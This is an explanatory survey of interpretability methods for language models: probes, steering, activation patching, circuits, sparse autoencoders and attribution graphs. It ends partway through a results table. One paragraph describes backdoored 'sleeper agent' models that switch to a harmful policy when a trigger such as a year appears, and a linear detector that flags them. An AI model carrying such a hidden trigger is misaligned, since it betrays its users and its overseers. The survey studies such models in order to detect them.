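# Combining concept reading with mechanism analysis in neural network interpretability

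## What do concept reading and mechanism analysis each show?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine its output, and nobody can tell what those numbers do just by looking at them. Most recent research concerns language models, which take in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a score for every token that could come next.

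Concept reading methods search a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) for a property that people have a name for, such as toxicity or sentiment. Mechanism analysis methods work out which components compute a behaviour and how those components pass information on. *Opening the Black Box of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses the common labels "top-down" for studying concepts in representations and "bottom-up" for studying components.

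Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, give an example in which the two families answer different questions. A model receives a text that opens with "The harassment report included:", continues with a toxic quotation, and ends with "The platform". Its top prediction for the next word is "removed", which is polite. One question is whether the model represented the quotation as toxic. If it did, a second question is whether that representation caused the prediction, since the words "harassment report" might have been enough.

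### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, with a few thousand entries in a small model. The vector starts out as a representation of the token itself, and every layer adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ computes

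$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after the attention module has added its part. Since layers only ever add, the vector at layer $\ell$ equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. (This leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component. For any one input that is close to multiplication by a single number, so the additive picture survives, with a factor that changes from input to input.)

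An attention module consists of several heads that work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head computes a "query", a "key" and a "value" from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and turns the matches into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the weighted sum of the values by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. In the harassment example, only attention can carry information about the quotation to the word "platform", where the model computes its prediction.

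An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ into a larger space and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible next token.

### Reading a concept

The standard tool for concept reading is the linear probe. To build one for toxicity, a researcher collects texts with the labels "toxic" and "harmless", runs the model on them, saves the residual stream at some layer and position, and trains a linear classifier on the saved vectors:

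$$\hat y = g(\theta^\top h_\ell + b).$$

The function $g$ turns a number into a probability, and training fits only $\theta$ and $b$, leaving the language model unchanged. The vector $\theta$ is a concept direction, and $\theta^\top h_\ell$ is the probe score, which measures how far the activation on a given text lies along that direction. Palit and colleagues distinguish this score from the probe's accuracy, which is a property of a whole dataset. A probe can be 95% accurate and still give a poor score to a particular text.

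A cheaper recipe needs no classifier at all. Take the mean activation over the toxic texts and subtract the mean over the harmless ones:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{toxic}] - \mathbb{E}[h_\ell \mid \text{harmless}].$$

This difference-in-means direction $v$ can differ from the probe's direction. If the two groups form Gaussian clouds with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier points along $\Sigma^{-1}v$, which gives less weight to dimensions where activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. So a direction that separates two groups well can be a poor description of how they differ.

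Either kind of direction can serve as a steering vector. While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. Barez and colleagues describe the best-known case, the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues built from prompts that a model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Moving activations along this direction strongly changes how often the model refuses.

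All this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction $\phi$ in activation space. Adding $\phi$ to an activation should then strengthen the concept's influence on behaviour, and the projection $\phi^\top h$ should approximately measure how strongly the concept is present. In the strong version of the hypothesis, every concept works like this, so an activation is roughly a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. The weak version covers only some concepts, and the success of probes and steering vectors across many models supports it. Barez and colleagues argue against the strong version, citing algorithmic representations that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems right. Even when a direction can be used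 to steer a behaviour such as refusal, it may not be the only or complete way the model represents that concept.

### Decodable and used

A probe that scores well shows that information is decodable, meaning that a simple function can extract it from the activations. It does not show that the model uses the information. In the harassment example, a probe might detect a strong toxicity signal at some middle layer even though the later layers produce "removed" using only the phrase "harassment report", not the toxicity signal.

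Barez and colleagues list two more reasons a probe's accuracy can be misleading. First, the probe may detect something correlated with the concept, such as swear words when the concept is toxicity. Palit and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on paired contexts to separate toxic intent from surface keywords. Second, the probe may be flexible enough to find patterns in noise. Hewitt and Liang check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and subtracting its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. If the gap is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the representation. This check doesn't detect idle information, however, because a probe that passes it can still read a signal that no later layer uses.

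For that, researchers have to intervene. One way is to delete the concept and see whether behaviour changes. With a probe direction $w$, the edit

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\, w$$

removes the component of the activation along $w$. This is the basic step of amnesic probing. If "removed" drops out of first place after the edit, something along $w$ mattered. If nothing changes, the result is much less informative than it looks, because the model may hold a second copy of the information in another direction or send it by another path. The positive result has a weakness too: the edit can damage other concepts that overlap with $w$. A second way is to transplant. The researcher takes the component along $w$ from the run with the toxic quotation and inserts it into a run with a harmless one. If the output shifts towards what the toxic text would have produced, that component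 carries information which the later layers can use.

Steering is also an intervention, and it gives limited causal evidence by showing that a direction can change the output. But a large added vector can affect several features at once or activate a pathway that the model does not rely on for ordinary text, so steering does not establish whether natural variation along that direction changes the output in the unedited model.

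Concept reading may be enough for someone who only wants to detect harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues worked with "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular year, switches on a harmful policy. They built a detector from the difference in mean activations between prompts in which the assistant answers yes to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous and prompts in which it answers no. Although these prompts contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, Barez and colleagues report that the detector separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

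Andy Zou makes the general case for this attitude in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, by analogy with the ideal gas law. Pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict how a gas behaves without tracking its molecules. But statistical mechanics explains why the gas law holds and when it should fail, and there is no such theory for a probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues attribute their result to triggered and untriggered activations lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the detector's success is weak evidence that its direction means "danger", and it could fail without warning on another model where the activations lie closer together.

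### Finding the parts that matter

Mechanism analysis starts from interventions. Its basic experiment is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. For the harassment example, one could write a second text that is identical except for a harmless quotation of the same length, and choose a metric $M$, such as the logit of "removed" minus the logit of "published". Then one runs the toxic text, overwrites the output of a single component $S$ with the value $\tilde h_S$ from the harmless run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The component's importance is

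$$s_S = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{run with } S \text{ set to } \tilde h_S).$$

The reference value can also be zero or an average, which makes the experiment an ablation. Path patching applies the same idea to a single connection. It changes what one component passes to one later component, but not what the first component passes to any others.

The choice of second text matters because patching finds only the parts that account for a difference between two runs. Both texts here contain the words "harassment report", so a head that carries only that phrase has the same output in both runs, and patching it changes nothing. The head would score zero even if it were the main reason the model outputs "removed".

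Each patch costs a full run of the model, and a large model has a great many components and connections. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a gradient. Treat $M$ as a function of one activation $a$ and take the first-order approximation $M(\tilde a) \approx M(a) + \nabla M \cdot (\tilde a - a)$. The effect of the patch is then about

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial a} \cdot (a - \tilde a).$$

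Two forward passes give every $a$ and every $\tilde a$, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every component or connection. The estimate is a linear approximation of a nonlinear function, so it can miss the effect of a large change. Suppose a head puts 99% of its attention on one token. A small change to its query has almost no effect, so the gradient is near zero, but replacing the query with a very different one could shift the attention to another token and change the answer.

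Researchers can use the connection scores to look for a circuit, a subset of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour. One automated method, ACDC, works backwards from the output, patches each connection in turn, and cuts those whose effect falls below a threshold. A well-understood small circuit continues repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, a model with this circuit predicts C. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in a later layer attends to the position of C because it holds this information, and raises the logit of C. Barez and colleagues report that in a two-layer model made only of attention heads, these two kinds of head are enough to produce this behaviour.

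The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's behaviour that remains when only the circuit is left intact. The experimenter sets everything outside the circuit to its values from the contrasting run and computes

$$F = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{contrast}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{contrast}}}.$$

If the full model's logit difference is 5, the contrasting run gives 1 and the circuit alone gives 4, then $F = 0.75$. $F$ is only loosely a share, because it can exceed 1, for instance when the experimenter has switched off components that reduced the logit difference. It also becomes unstable when the full model and the contrasting run have similar outputs. Barez and colleagues say the typical circuit accounts for 60–80% of behavioural variance, and that circuits are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

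Even a perfectly faithful circuit has roughly the opposite gap to a probe, because it shows which components matter but not what information passes between them. Suppose that a dozen heads and four MLP blocks turn out to carry the prediction "removed". The information they pass along could be "this quotation is an insult", "this is reported speech", or "moderators act on things like this". Someone has to work out the meaning separately, which is hard to do for whole heads and MLP blocks because each takes part in many unrelated computations.

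### Dictionary features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons have the same problem, since many respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts. Superposition is a popular explanation, but it is not established. Under this explanation, the network represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions cannot all be perpendicular and have to share neurons.

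A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this sharing. It is a small network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. As Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, set it out, it computes

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $f$ keeps every entry of $z$ at zero or above. In the classic version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$. The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the right-hand term makes it costly to have many entries of $z$ active. The dictionary is often 32 or more times larger than the activation. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, with its activation $z_i$, is a dictionary feature.

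This training does not assign meanings to features. A researcher (or another language model) reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description, which may be wrong or incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words beginning with S that does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of the S feature's direction. They also report that often fewer than half of the features are the same when the training starts from a different random seed. This suggests that a dictionary gives one of several workable decompositions of a network, rather than a definitive list of its concepts.

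A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation but doesn't show how the network produced it. A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but it takes in the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output, so its features approximate the block's computation. A cross-layer transcoder lets each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

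With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, it becomes possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the dictionary features active on one prompt and whose edges estimate how much each contributes to later ones and to a chosen target. The procedure holds fixed two things from the original run, namely where each head attends and how much normalisation rescales each vector. What remains between one feature and the next is linear. For features $s$ and $t$ of single-layer transcoders, the edge is

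$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \; v_{\text{in},t}^\top \, J \, v_{\text{out},s}.$$

The vector $v_{\text{out},s}$ is the direction that $s$ adds to the residual stream, and the matrix $J$ carries it through the fixed attention patterns to the place where $t$ takes its input. The product with $v_{\text{in},t}$ measures how much the resulting vector pushes $t$ towards firing, and $z_s$ scales that product by how active $s$ was. Cross-layer transcoders need a sum of such terms, one for each layer that $s$ writes to. Extra "error nodes" represent whatever the transcoders did not reconstruct.

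These graphs come closer than a plain circuit to showing what passes between the parts, because many of their nodes have descriptions. Hanna and colleagues point out that a graph can miss important mechanisms when much of the influence flows from error nodes. They also note that the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it often fails to capture features that determine where heads attend. This is a substantial omission in the harassment example, where attention is the only link between the quotation and the prediction. The graph could show what the heads carried across but not why they attended to the quotation. The replacement is also rough. Barez and colleagues note that when cross-layer transcoders fully replaced the MLP blocks in an 18-layer model, without error corrections, the top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

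The target is usually the logit of a next token. Palit and colleagues call this the "token bottleneck". A graph for "removed" contains whatever helped to produce that word. If the model recognised the insult but that recognition did not affect the word, the graph need not include it.

### Starting from the middle

The toxicity probe identifies a named quantity but doesn't show where it came from or what effect it has later in the model. The circuit for "removed" traces causes, but the quantity of interest may be unlabeled in it or missing from it. The obvious way to combine the two methods is to apply mechanism analysis to what concept reading found. Middle-out work does this by starting from an intermediate representation and tracing it back to the input and forward to the output. Few studies trace in both directions. Existing combinations fall into four kinds.

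- Researchers take a probe's direction and trace what computes it, by measuring how much each head, MLP block or dictionary feature contributes to the probe score.
- They add a steering vector and follow it through the later layers, to find the components through which it changes the output.
- They use dictionary features as the basis for a probe, training the classifier on a few entries of $z$ in place of the raw activation, so that each input to the probe has its own description.
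- They write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following and match each of its variables to some part of the network. The theory behind this is causal abstraction, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a supervised method for finding the matching subspace.

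## Which components write a concept direction?

Tracing a probe's direction starts with bookkeeping. Since the residual stream is a sum and a probe score is a dot product, the score splits into one term per component:

$$\theta^\top h_\ell = \theta^\top x_0 + \sum_c \theta^\top o_c.$$

Here $x_0$ is the token's embedding (its starting vector) and $o_c$ is what component $c$ adds at this position. The term $\theta^\top o_c$ is the component's direct contribution, and a component "writes" the direction if this term is large.

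Take a toy model with two-dimensional activations and the concept direction (0.6, 0.8):

| Component | Output | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| Head A | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Head B | (0, −1) | −0.8 |
| MLP | (1, 2) | 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 |
| Sum | (4, 2) | 4.0 |

The MLP contributes the most here, but it may not help distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones. If it also contributes 2.2 on every harmless text, it shifts all scores equally and the probe's threshold offsets the shift. The difference between a component's contributions on two kinds of input is usually more useful. In a refusal circuit described in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), the MLP blocks pointed along the refusal direction about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads did so only on the harmful ones.

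### What the sum misses

The sum is exact only if $o_c$ is what the component actually adds. Some model families rescale a component's output before adding it, so recording the output before that step gives the wrong terms. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports this problem in the Gemma-2 models, where the recorded parts missed the actual change in the stream by a median of 94%, and by less than one part in ten million after the measurement was moved past the extra normalisation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a reconstruction of 3.05 for OLMo-3-7B before correcting for normalisation and 0.9999 after, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding up the terms and comparing the sum with the measured total is easy, so a decomposition without this check deserves some suspicion.

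If a probe reads the stream after normalisation, its score is harder to attribute to individual components. The score is roughly $\theta^\top h / \lVert h \rVert$, and every component affects the length $\lVert h \rVert$, so a component can change the score even if its own dot product with $\theta$ is zero.

The sum also leaves out indirect effects. In the toy model, the MLP reads the stream after head A has written to it, so some of the MLP's 2.2 may be due to head A. Large contributions can also cancel. Two heads that write +5 and −5 would rank near the top by size, even though their contributions to the score add up to zero.

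Activation patching partly solves this problem if the metric is the probe score itself, $M = \theta^\top h_\ell$, instead of a logit. Suppose head A outputs (0, 0) on a harmless text. The researcher patches that value into the toxic run, and the MLP, which now reads a different vector, outputs (0, 1) instead of (1, 2). The score falls from 4.0 to 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.8 = 0.6. Head A's direct contribution accounts for 2.0 of this 3.4 drop, and its influence on the MLP accounts for the other 1.4. The researcher can isolate the direct contribution by patching again with the MLP held at its original output. Patching also captures the effect of normalisation, because the rest of the model runs on the patched value.

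However, the effects no longer add up to the score, because the 1.4 counts towards both head A and the MLP. A later component may also compensate for the missing head and make that head look unimportant. And the measurement ends at the probe's layer, so it can't show whether anything later uses the direction. Steering experiments address what a direction does downstream.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) first scores attention heads by how well their outputs align with a direction common to both kinds of refusal, then tests the highest-scoring heads by intervention. In all three models, ablating the top five heads lowered the projection onto the direction more than ablating random heads did, and patching those heads into control prompts raised it. The paper states that this is not a complete causal circuit, since the experiments identify heads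 that affect the projection but not what those heads respond to.

### Sentiment

In an early case study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) traced a concept direction back to the input words. They looked for a sentiment direction in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, using a few dozen positive and negative adjectives. Five fitting methods gave similar directions. In GPT-2 small's first layer, the difference-in-means and linear-probe directions had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

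They then worked out how GPT-2 small completes a short movie review. Each review contained an adjective such as "incredible" or "horrible" and a matching verb such as "enjoyed" or "hated", and ended with "This movie is". They measured the logit difference between positive and negative completions, not the probe score, and found a circuit of nine heads by path patching backwards from the output. Some heads, mainly in layer 7, attend from the second occurrence of "movie" to the adjective and the verb, and store a summary of the sentiment at that otherwise neutral word. Later heads read the adjective, the verb and the summary, and write the result to the last position.

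Tigges and colleagues found the circuit by working back from the model's output, then tested how much of its effect depends on the sentiment direction. Patching the circuit at the adjective and verb along that direction alone flipped the model's preference in 58.3% of cases, compared with 97% when they patched all directions. The direction therefore carries more than half of what the circuit uses from those two words, but tracing only the probe score would have missed the sizeable remainder.

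This trace reaches the input tokens, but the task is easy because positive and negative adjectives already form separate clusters in the token embeddings. The nine heads mostly move sentiment information between token positions. Negation requires further computation: in "Don't doubt it", the sentiment score at "doubt" starts out negative and turns positive over the layers of GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues found a neuron in layer 3 that activates on "hesitate" after a negation, and compared "I would not hesitate" with "I would always hesitate" to find which components drive it. The main contributors were three heads and the layer-2 MLP block. One of the heads attends from "hesitate" to the previous word if that word is "not". This trace also reaches individual words, but it covers only one neuron and one pair of sentences, and the study otherwise mostly did not examine the MLP blocks.

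### Board positions in Othello

The Othello experiments show how much a probe's results depend on choosing the right label. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a transformer that predicts the next move from only the list of moves so far, and probed it for the state of each square on the board. To predict legal moves, the model has to keep track of the discs, including those that change colour when a player captures them. The version in *From States to Dynamics* (2026) has 8 layers and 25.3 million parameters, and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

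Linear probes do poorly when the labels are "black", "white" and "empty", but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that they work well by layer 4 when the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. The two codings contain the same information, but because the players take turns, converting one into the other means swapping the colours at every second move. This requires multiplying two variables, the disc's colour and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't compute that product.

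*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes on the model's activations with probes on a summary of the moves, which records where players placed discs but ignores captures. When predicting black/white labels, probes reached 74.5% accuracy on the activations and 76.8% on the summary, and adding the activations to the summary did not improve accuracy. A researcher who traced the black/white direction through the network would therefore have been tracing disc placement. For mine/yours labels, accuracy was 98.6% on the activations and 80.8% on the summary, so the mine/yours probe picks up a board state that can't be computed accurately without simulating captures.

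The mine/yours directions also seem to be the only linear copy of this information at their layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a probe on layer 5 scored 99.4%. When its directions were removed from the activations, a newly trained probe scored 33%, no better than guessing among three labels. If there were other copies, tracing the source of one would leave the others unexplained.

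These comparisons relate the probe to the input without examining the components in between. They show that the network has to compute placements and captures, but not how much each head or neuron contributes to the probe's score. Finding rule-following neurons brings us closer to the heuristics the network uses. However, a neuron that uses the board state to recognise a legal move is downstream of the direction, so identifying the neurons that write the direction requires separate evidence.

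### Truth

The embedding of a single word cannot encode a concept such as truth, because a word like "planet" is neither true nor false on its own. Vicidomini studied 14 models of up to about 3 billion parameters, using 250 pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet." The truth axis is the direction that accounts for most of the difference within pairs. Vicidomini read it at the final full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so the token's embedding contributes nothing to the difference.

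For each layer, the decomposition measures whether the attention module and the MLP block each contribute more along the axis for the true sentence or for the false one. In the first result, the MLP block at the layer where truth is easiest to read wrote towards truth, and the next MLP block wrote against it. But this switch from towards to against moved whenever the axis came from a different layer. The axis after a given block depends partly on that block's own output, so the block's output will tend to align with it.

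Fitting the axis just before the MLP block writes removes the circularity and in many cases reverses the sign of the MLP's contribution. In block 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the MLP's gap between true and false sentences went from +0.57 to −0.41 standard deviations, while attention's gap was +1.31 on the corrected axis. In block 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP's gap went from +0.54 to −1.17. In models without mixture-of-experts layers, attention generally writes towards truth and the MLP blocks write against it. In one of the two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many small MLPs, the MLP block at the peak wrote towards truth. The sign reversals are a concern for anyone who decomposes a probe score, because the usual practice is to train the probe on the full stream and then ask which components wrote the direction.

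Attention's leading role is partly due to where the measurement is taken. The full stop carries no information about the Sun, so only attention can bring any there. The MLP result is more surprising, and interventions partly support it. Switching off the MLP blocks in the three layers after the peak made truth easier to read in all nine models tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.847, whereas switching off attention lowered it to 0.593. But removing only the part of an MLP block's output that lies along the axis raised the AUROC by just 0.014 on average. MLP blocks therefore do make truth harder to read, but writing directly against the axis explains little of the effect. The tracing also covers only whole attention modules and MLP blocks, not single heads or the words they attend to.

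Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, traced a truth direction back to the input embeddings, but in a much simpler model. The model has one attention layer with a single head, followed by normalisation, and no MLP. Each training sequence has four tokens: a subject $x$, its attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$. Either both attributes are correct or both are random, so a model that recognises a false first pair can be less confident about the second attribute.

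Write $g(x)$ for the correct attribute of $x$, $e$ for the input embedding of a token and $u$ for the direction that raises its logit. At the position of $y$, the trained head adds, up to a constant factor,

$$\bigl(\beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y\bigr) + \bigl(\alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \alpha_1 e_x\bigr),$$

with all four coefficients positive. If the pair is true, then $g^{-1}(y) = x$ and $g(x) = y$. The first two terms now lie along the same direction with opposite signs, and so do the last two, so they partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Its squared length is smaller by $2\alpha_1\alpha_2 + 2\beta_1\beta_2$. Normalisation then divides by the length of the whole stream. Anything that is the same in every sequence, such as the embedding of the position, comes out larger after a true pair, and a linear probe can read that.

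Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation no linear probe could separate true from false statements at that position. This is close to a worst case for splitting the normalised score by component. The contributions would sum exactly to the score, but the split would wrongly credit the position embedding, which is identical for true and false statements before normalisation.

Another version of the model, with learned embeddings and 512 subjects, memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. As before, it was readable only after normalisation. The embeddings of a subject and its correct attribute had become roughly opposite along their main axis of variation, which explains the cancellation.

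Whether large models do anything similar is an open question. In Llama-3-8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that putting two false sentences before a statement, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely. This fits their account of why a model would keep track of truth, but it doesn't test the circuit, and they think the same mechanism is unlikely to apply to real language models.

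### Harmfulness and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction can make a model treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's judgement of the request. A mechanism analysis therefore needs to trace which components write each direction and explain how the two are linked.

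*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. To locate harmfulness, the study trained probes on the output of each attention module and MLP block. Averaged over layers, attention outputs separated harmful from harmless prompts better than MLP outputs did in all 36 models, with the biggest gap in early layers. The prompts also became easier to separate in the residual stream after an early attention module's output was added, but not after an MLP's was.

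The refusal analysis used a different measure. It applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the logits of words typical of refusing with those of words typical of complying. A module's contribution is the change in this score from just before to just after it writes to the stream. Like dot products, these contributions add up to the total, but each depends on what earlier modules have written because the readout is nonlinear.

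In all 18 instruction-tuned models, MLP blocks raised the refusal score on harmful prompts (relative to harmless ones) more than attention did. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of the MLPs' positive contributions, up from 23% in the base models. Positive and negative contributions cancelled to a large extent. The MLPs' negative contributions were 0.78 times the size of their positive ones before tuning and 0.32 times afterwards. For attention, the ratio fell from 1.66 to 1.20, so its net direct contribution was still slightly against refusal.

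Those totals come from a direct decomposition, so they leave out the part of attention's influence on refusal that goes through the MLP blocks. Weng and colleagues found this influence by patching. They altered attention modules early in the network, which shifted the final refusal score, and then restored the later MLP blocks to their original outputs. This removed much of the shift, and more than restoring later attention modules did.

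This does not fit easily with the refusal circuit in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, where attention accounted for the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and MLPs wrote towards refusal on both. The results may differ because one measurement uses a direction in activation space and the other uses a set of output words. Measuring with output words favours late layers, where the residual stream is already close to an answer, but this can't explain why tuning increased the late layers' share so much. Until someone applies both measurements to the same models, the claim that MLPs write refusal can only be made relative to a particular measurement.

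Reblitz-Richardson measured how much individual attention heads in OLMo-3-7B contribute to the refusal direction at the last token before the model's answer. The contribution is spread across many heads. The top head accounts for 11.7% of the attention heads' specific contribution, the top ten for 45%, and the top 67 for 80%. MLP blocks supply 38% of everything written to the direction at that position. None of the top ten heads simply copies a harmfulness signal.

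A list like this doesn't show what the heads respond to, so Reblitz-Richardson patched parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs and measured the change in two projections, one onto the refusal direction and one onto a direction for the model's moral judgements. Patching increasingly large parts of a subspace for moral content reproduced up to 66% of the full patch's effect on judgement, but at most 27% of its effect on refusal. Patching a single harmfulness direction reproduced about the same share of the effect on refusal (33%). This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a fairly narrow harm signal and not on most of what the model represents about right and wrong. The evidence is thin because the confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. The result also differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where patching broad moral content reproduced 85%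 of the effect on refusal.

The refusal studies identify a rough pathway from attention to MLP blocks and, in one model, a long list of attention heads with a partial account of what they read. None of the studies traces the harm signal back to the words of a request. Attribution graphs aimed at a probe are an attempt to do this, using dictionary features as the units instead of whole heads and blocks.

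### Tracing along answer directions

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, use the same decomposition without training a probe. To find the circuit that answers "Paris" rather than "Rome", they run each word through the model on its own and subtract the final activations to get a direction $\Delta r$. They then run two contrasting prompts, one about France and one about Italy, and score each component by how much its output differs between the prompts along $\Delta r$. The scores add up to the total difference along that direction, as in the toy example.

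To include indirect effects, the method also scores connections. The two answer words give an attention head different keys, and the difference corresponds to a residual stream direction that the head's key computation would pick up. The method credits each earlier component with its share of the signal along that direction. It does the same for queries and values, weights the three by how much each affects the head's output, and passes importance backwards from the last layer to the first. It doesn't require gradients or patching the whole model.

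Saurez and colleagues tested the new method on three standard tasks, such as subject-verb agreement, in four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. They measured error as the average gap between the circuit's faithfulness and perfect faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes. When the task was to identify who receives an object in a sentence with two names, the new method's error in GPT-2 small was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for attribution patching. In Llama-3.2-1B, both methods had an error of 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in the same model, both had an error of 0.13, while a more refined gradient-based version of attribution patching had 0.05. The new method is therefore roughly as accurate as plain attribution patching and usually less accurate than the refined version.

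A decent ranking of components on three tasks is respectable for a method built from dot products, but it falls far short of establishing the hypothesis behind the method, that a component belongs to a circuit if and only if the isolated answer words activate it differently. The method also leaves out normalisation. Because it uses only the last token position, it can identify heads that bring the answer to the end of the prompt, but it can't trace the answer back through earlier positions to the words it came from.

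## Can an attribution graph explain a probe instead of a token?

The decompositions above attribute a concept direction to whole heads and MLP blocks, and most of them don't trace it back to the words of the prompt. An attribution graph has smaller units and traces back to the input tokens, but it normally explains a next-token logit. Palit and colleagues propose Concept-Targeted Attribution (CTA), which uses an attribution graph to explain a probe's score instead.

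The choice of target affects which features an attribution graph includes. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the toxicity probe reads the first, and the logit of "removed" depends only on the second. A feature that detects insults adds (5, 0.1) to the stream, and a feature that detects reports of misconduct adds (0.1, 5). The insult feature contributes 5 to the probe score but only 0.1 to the logit, so a graph for "removed" would probably leave it out, even if the model represented the insult clearly. A graph for the probe would keep the insult feature and leave out the misconduct feature.

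### From a probe score back to the prompt

Palit and colleagues studied four concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B: toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and "reasoning" (questions that need several steps rather than recall of one fact). For each concept, they ran 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative texts through the model and saved the residual stream at the last token. The concept direction at each layer is the difference between the positive and negative means, scaled to length one.

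Next they chose a layer to explain. They picked the layer where the mean score of the positive texts rises most steeply, provided the probe's accuracy there is close to its peak, and called it the belief point. They didn't use the layer where the probe is most accurate because it may come many layers after the model computed the concept, since the residual stream carries information forward. In Gemma, which has 26 layers, the belief point is layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. Because the rule measures the rise only on positive texts, a component that adds the same amount to every text's score, like the MLP in the earlier toy model, could produce a steep rise without helping to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones.

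Cross-layer transcoders then take the place of the MLP blocks, and the graph is built as usual except for the edges into the target. For a feature $s$ with activation $z_s$, that edge is

$$A_{s \to \theta} = z_s \sum_k \theta^\top J_k \, v_{s,k},$$

where $v_{s,k}$ is what the feature adds to the MLP output at layer $k$, and $J_k$ carries it to the last token at the probe's layer, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed. This is the same bookkeeping as for heads and MLP blocks, with features as the units. The edges between features then extend the trace back to the prompt. Pruning keeps the features that account for 80% of the effect on the target. CTA inherits the transcoders' reconstruction errors, and it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

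### Removing each graph's features

Palit and colleagues tested whether the two targets pick out different computations. They built a probe graph and a logit graph for each of 50 prompts per concept. They removed the features found only in the probe graph, then those found only in the logit graph, then those found in both. Each cell below gives the probe score after removal and, in brackets, how often the top next token changed.

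| Probe | Score before | Probe-only removed | Logit-only removed | Shared removed |
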